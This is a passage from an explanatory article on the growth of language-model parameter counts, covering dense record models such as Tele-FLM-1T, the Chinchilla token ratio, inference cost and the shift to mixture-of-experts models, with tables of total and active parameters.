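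T5's ratio of 91 tokens per parameter is not comparable with the others. Each token passes through only half the network, and T5 was trained to predict only about 15% of the trillion tokens, or roughly 14 per parameter, whereas Chinchilla's models predicted every token. T5 clearly did not lack training text as GPT-3 did, but Chinchilla's ratio of 20 cannot be used to judge whether 11 billion parameters was too few.

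### Dense records after GPT-3

Huawei's PanGu-α reached 200 billion parameters in April 2021, and Microsoft and Nvidia announced the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG that October. According to Nvidia's developer site, training Megatron-Turing NLG combined the methods used for earlier record-size models, splitting each layer 8 ways and the stack of layers 35 ways. One copy of the model therefore occupied 280 processors. Google's PaLM followed in April 2022 with 540 billion parameters, only 2% more.

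At least one larger dense language model exists. *52B to 1T* (Li, Yao and colleagues, July 2024) reported Tele-FLM-1T, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and China Telecom. It has 140 layers, a width d of 20,480 and a feed-forward width of 98,304. Its feed-forward blocks use a newer design with three matrices instead of two.

| Part of Tele-FLM-1T | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
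| Attention | 140 × 4 × 20,480² | 234.9 billion |
| Feed-forward | 140 × 3 × 20,480 × 98,304 | 845.6 billion |
| Two vocabulary tables | 2 × 80,000 × 20,480 | 3.3 billion |
| Total | | 1,083.7 billion |

The team lacked the resources to train a model of about one trillion parameters from the start, so it grew one from a smaller model. It trained a 52-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, enlarged it to 102 billion parameters and trained that on 300 billion more. It then enlarged the model tenfold and trained it on a final 15.7 billion tokens. At each enlargement, the team first multiplied the new parts' contribution to the output by zero, then gradually raised the multiplier to one so that the model did not lose what it had already learned.

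Tele-FLM-1T, at twice the size of PaLM, is formally the largest dense model to have finished its planned training. But at full size it was trained on only one token for every 69 parameters. Li and colleagues lacked the resources for a full set of benchmark tests or a comparison with a model trained at full size throughout, so there is little evidence of what the extra parameters contributed.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes a trillion-parameter run on the US supercomputer Frontier as a test of a few hours on about 100 million tokens, which is far too little training to produce a finished model.

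### More text and cheaper answers

By the Chinchilla rule, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model only about three times as large. Many developers built even smaller ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget, which leaves out the cost of running the model afterward.

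A 51-billion-parameter model would have been best for GPT-3's training compute. By the corrected formula, a model half that size could reach the same loss by training on 2.6 trillion tokens, about 100 per parameter. Training it would take 29% more compute, but processing each token afterward would take half as much. The smaller model would use less compute overall once users had put about 1.8 trillion tokens through it, which a popular service can do quickly.

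Huawei's models illustrate the change. Four years after the 200-billion-parameter PanGu-α, Yin et al. (2025) reported Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters trained on 13.2 trillion tokens, or 98 tokens per parameter.

### The turn to sparse models

Mixtures of experts are another way to limit the computation per token, because they can add parameters with little extra arithmetic. Li and colleagues cited four recent models as signs of a trend toward a trillion parameters, and three of them, from Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI, were mixtures of experts. The fourth, Meta's Llama 3, was a dense model with just over 400 billion parameters.

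Work on training software has moved the same way. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's latest method for splitting up models, and several of the researchers behind Megatron-LM worked on it. The largest test ran a mixture of experts with 2 trillion parameters on 12,288 processors at 13 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, about 860 times the speed reported for Megatron-LM in 2019.

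Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* lists total and active parameters for models whose weights anyone can download. The table combines these figures with those from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026). When Franzen wrote in early October, Mistral planned to release the model's weights later that month.

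| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1 trillion | 42 billion | 4.2% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 774 billion | 50 billion | 6.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 5.3% |
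| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 2.9% |
| GPT-3, for comparison | 175 billion | 175 billion | 100% |

Total parameter counts have kept rising. In July 2026 Kimi described K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters, 16 times as many as GPT-3. But none of the 2026 models in the table uses as many parameters per token as GPT-3 did, and most use less than a third as many.

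Total size is also a weak guide to quality among these models. On Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 324 and Qwen3.8 scores 318, though Qwen3.8 has more than four times as many parameters. DeepSeek found that its smaller V4 model, with 284 billion total parameters and 13 billion active, beat its predecessor, with 671 billion and 37 billion, on a wide range of tests.

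Developers now also spend computation while a model is answering, by having it write out a long chain of reasoning first. With the same weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 319 on the index at its "high" reasoning setting and 324 at "max". DeepSeek reports that the smaller V4 model comes close to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when allowed to reason for longer. The smaller model uses just over a quarter of V4-Pro's computation per token, but remains slightly behind on factual knowledge and the most complex multistep tasks. The gap in knowledge fits GPT-3's results, where factual recall improved with every increase in size.

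These figures cover only open models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers of leading closed models seldom publish parameter counts, so figures for their recent models are outside estimates, usually inferred from prices and speeds. One of these developers could have trained a dense model larger than Tele-FLM-1T without outsiders knowing.
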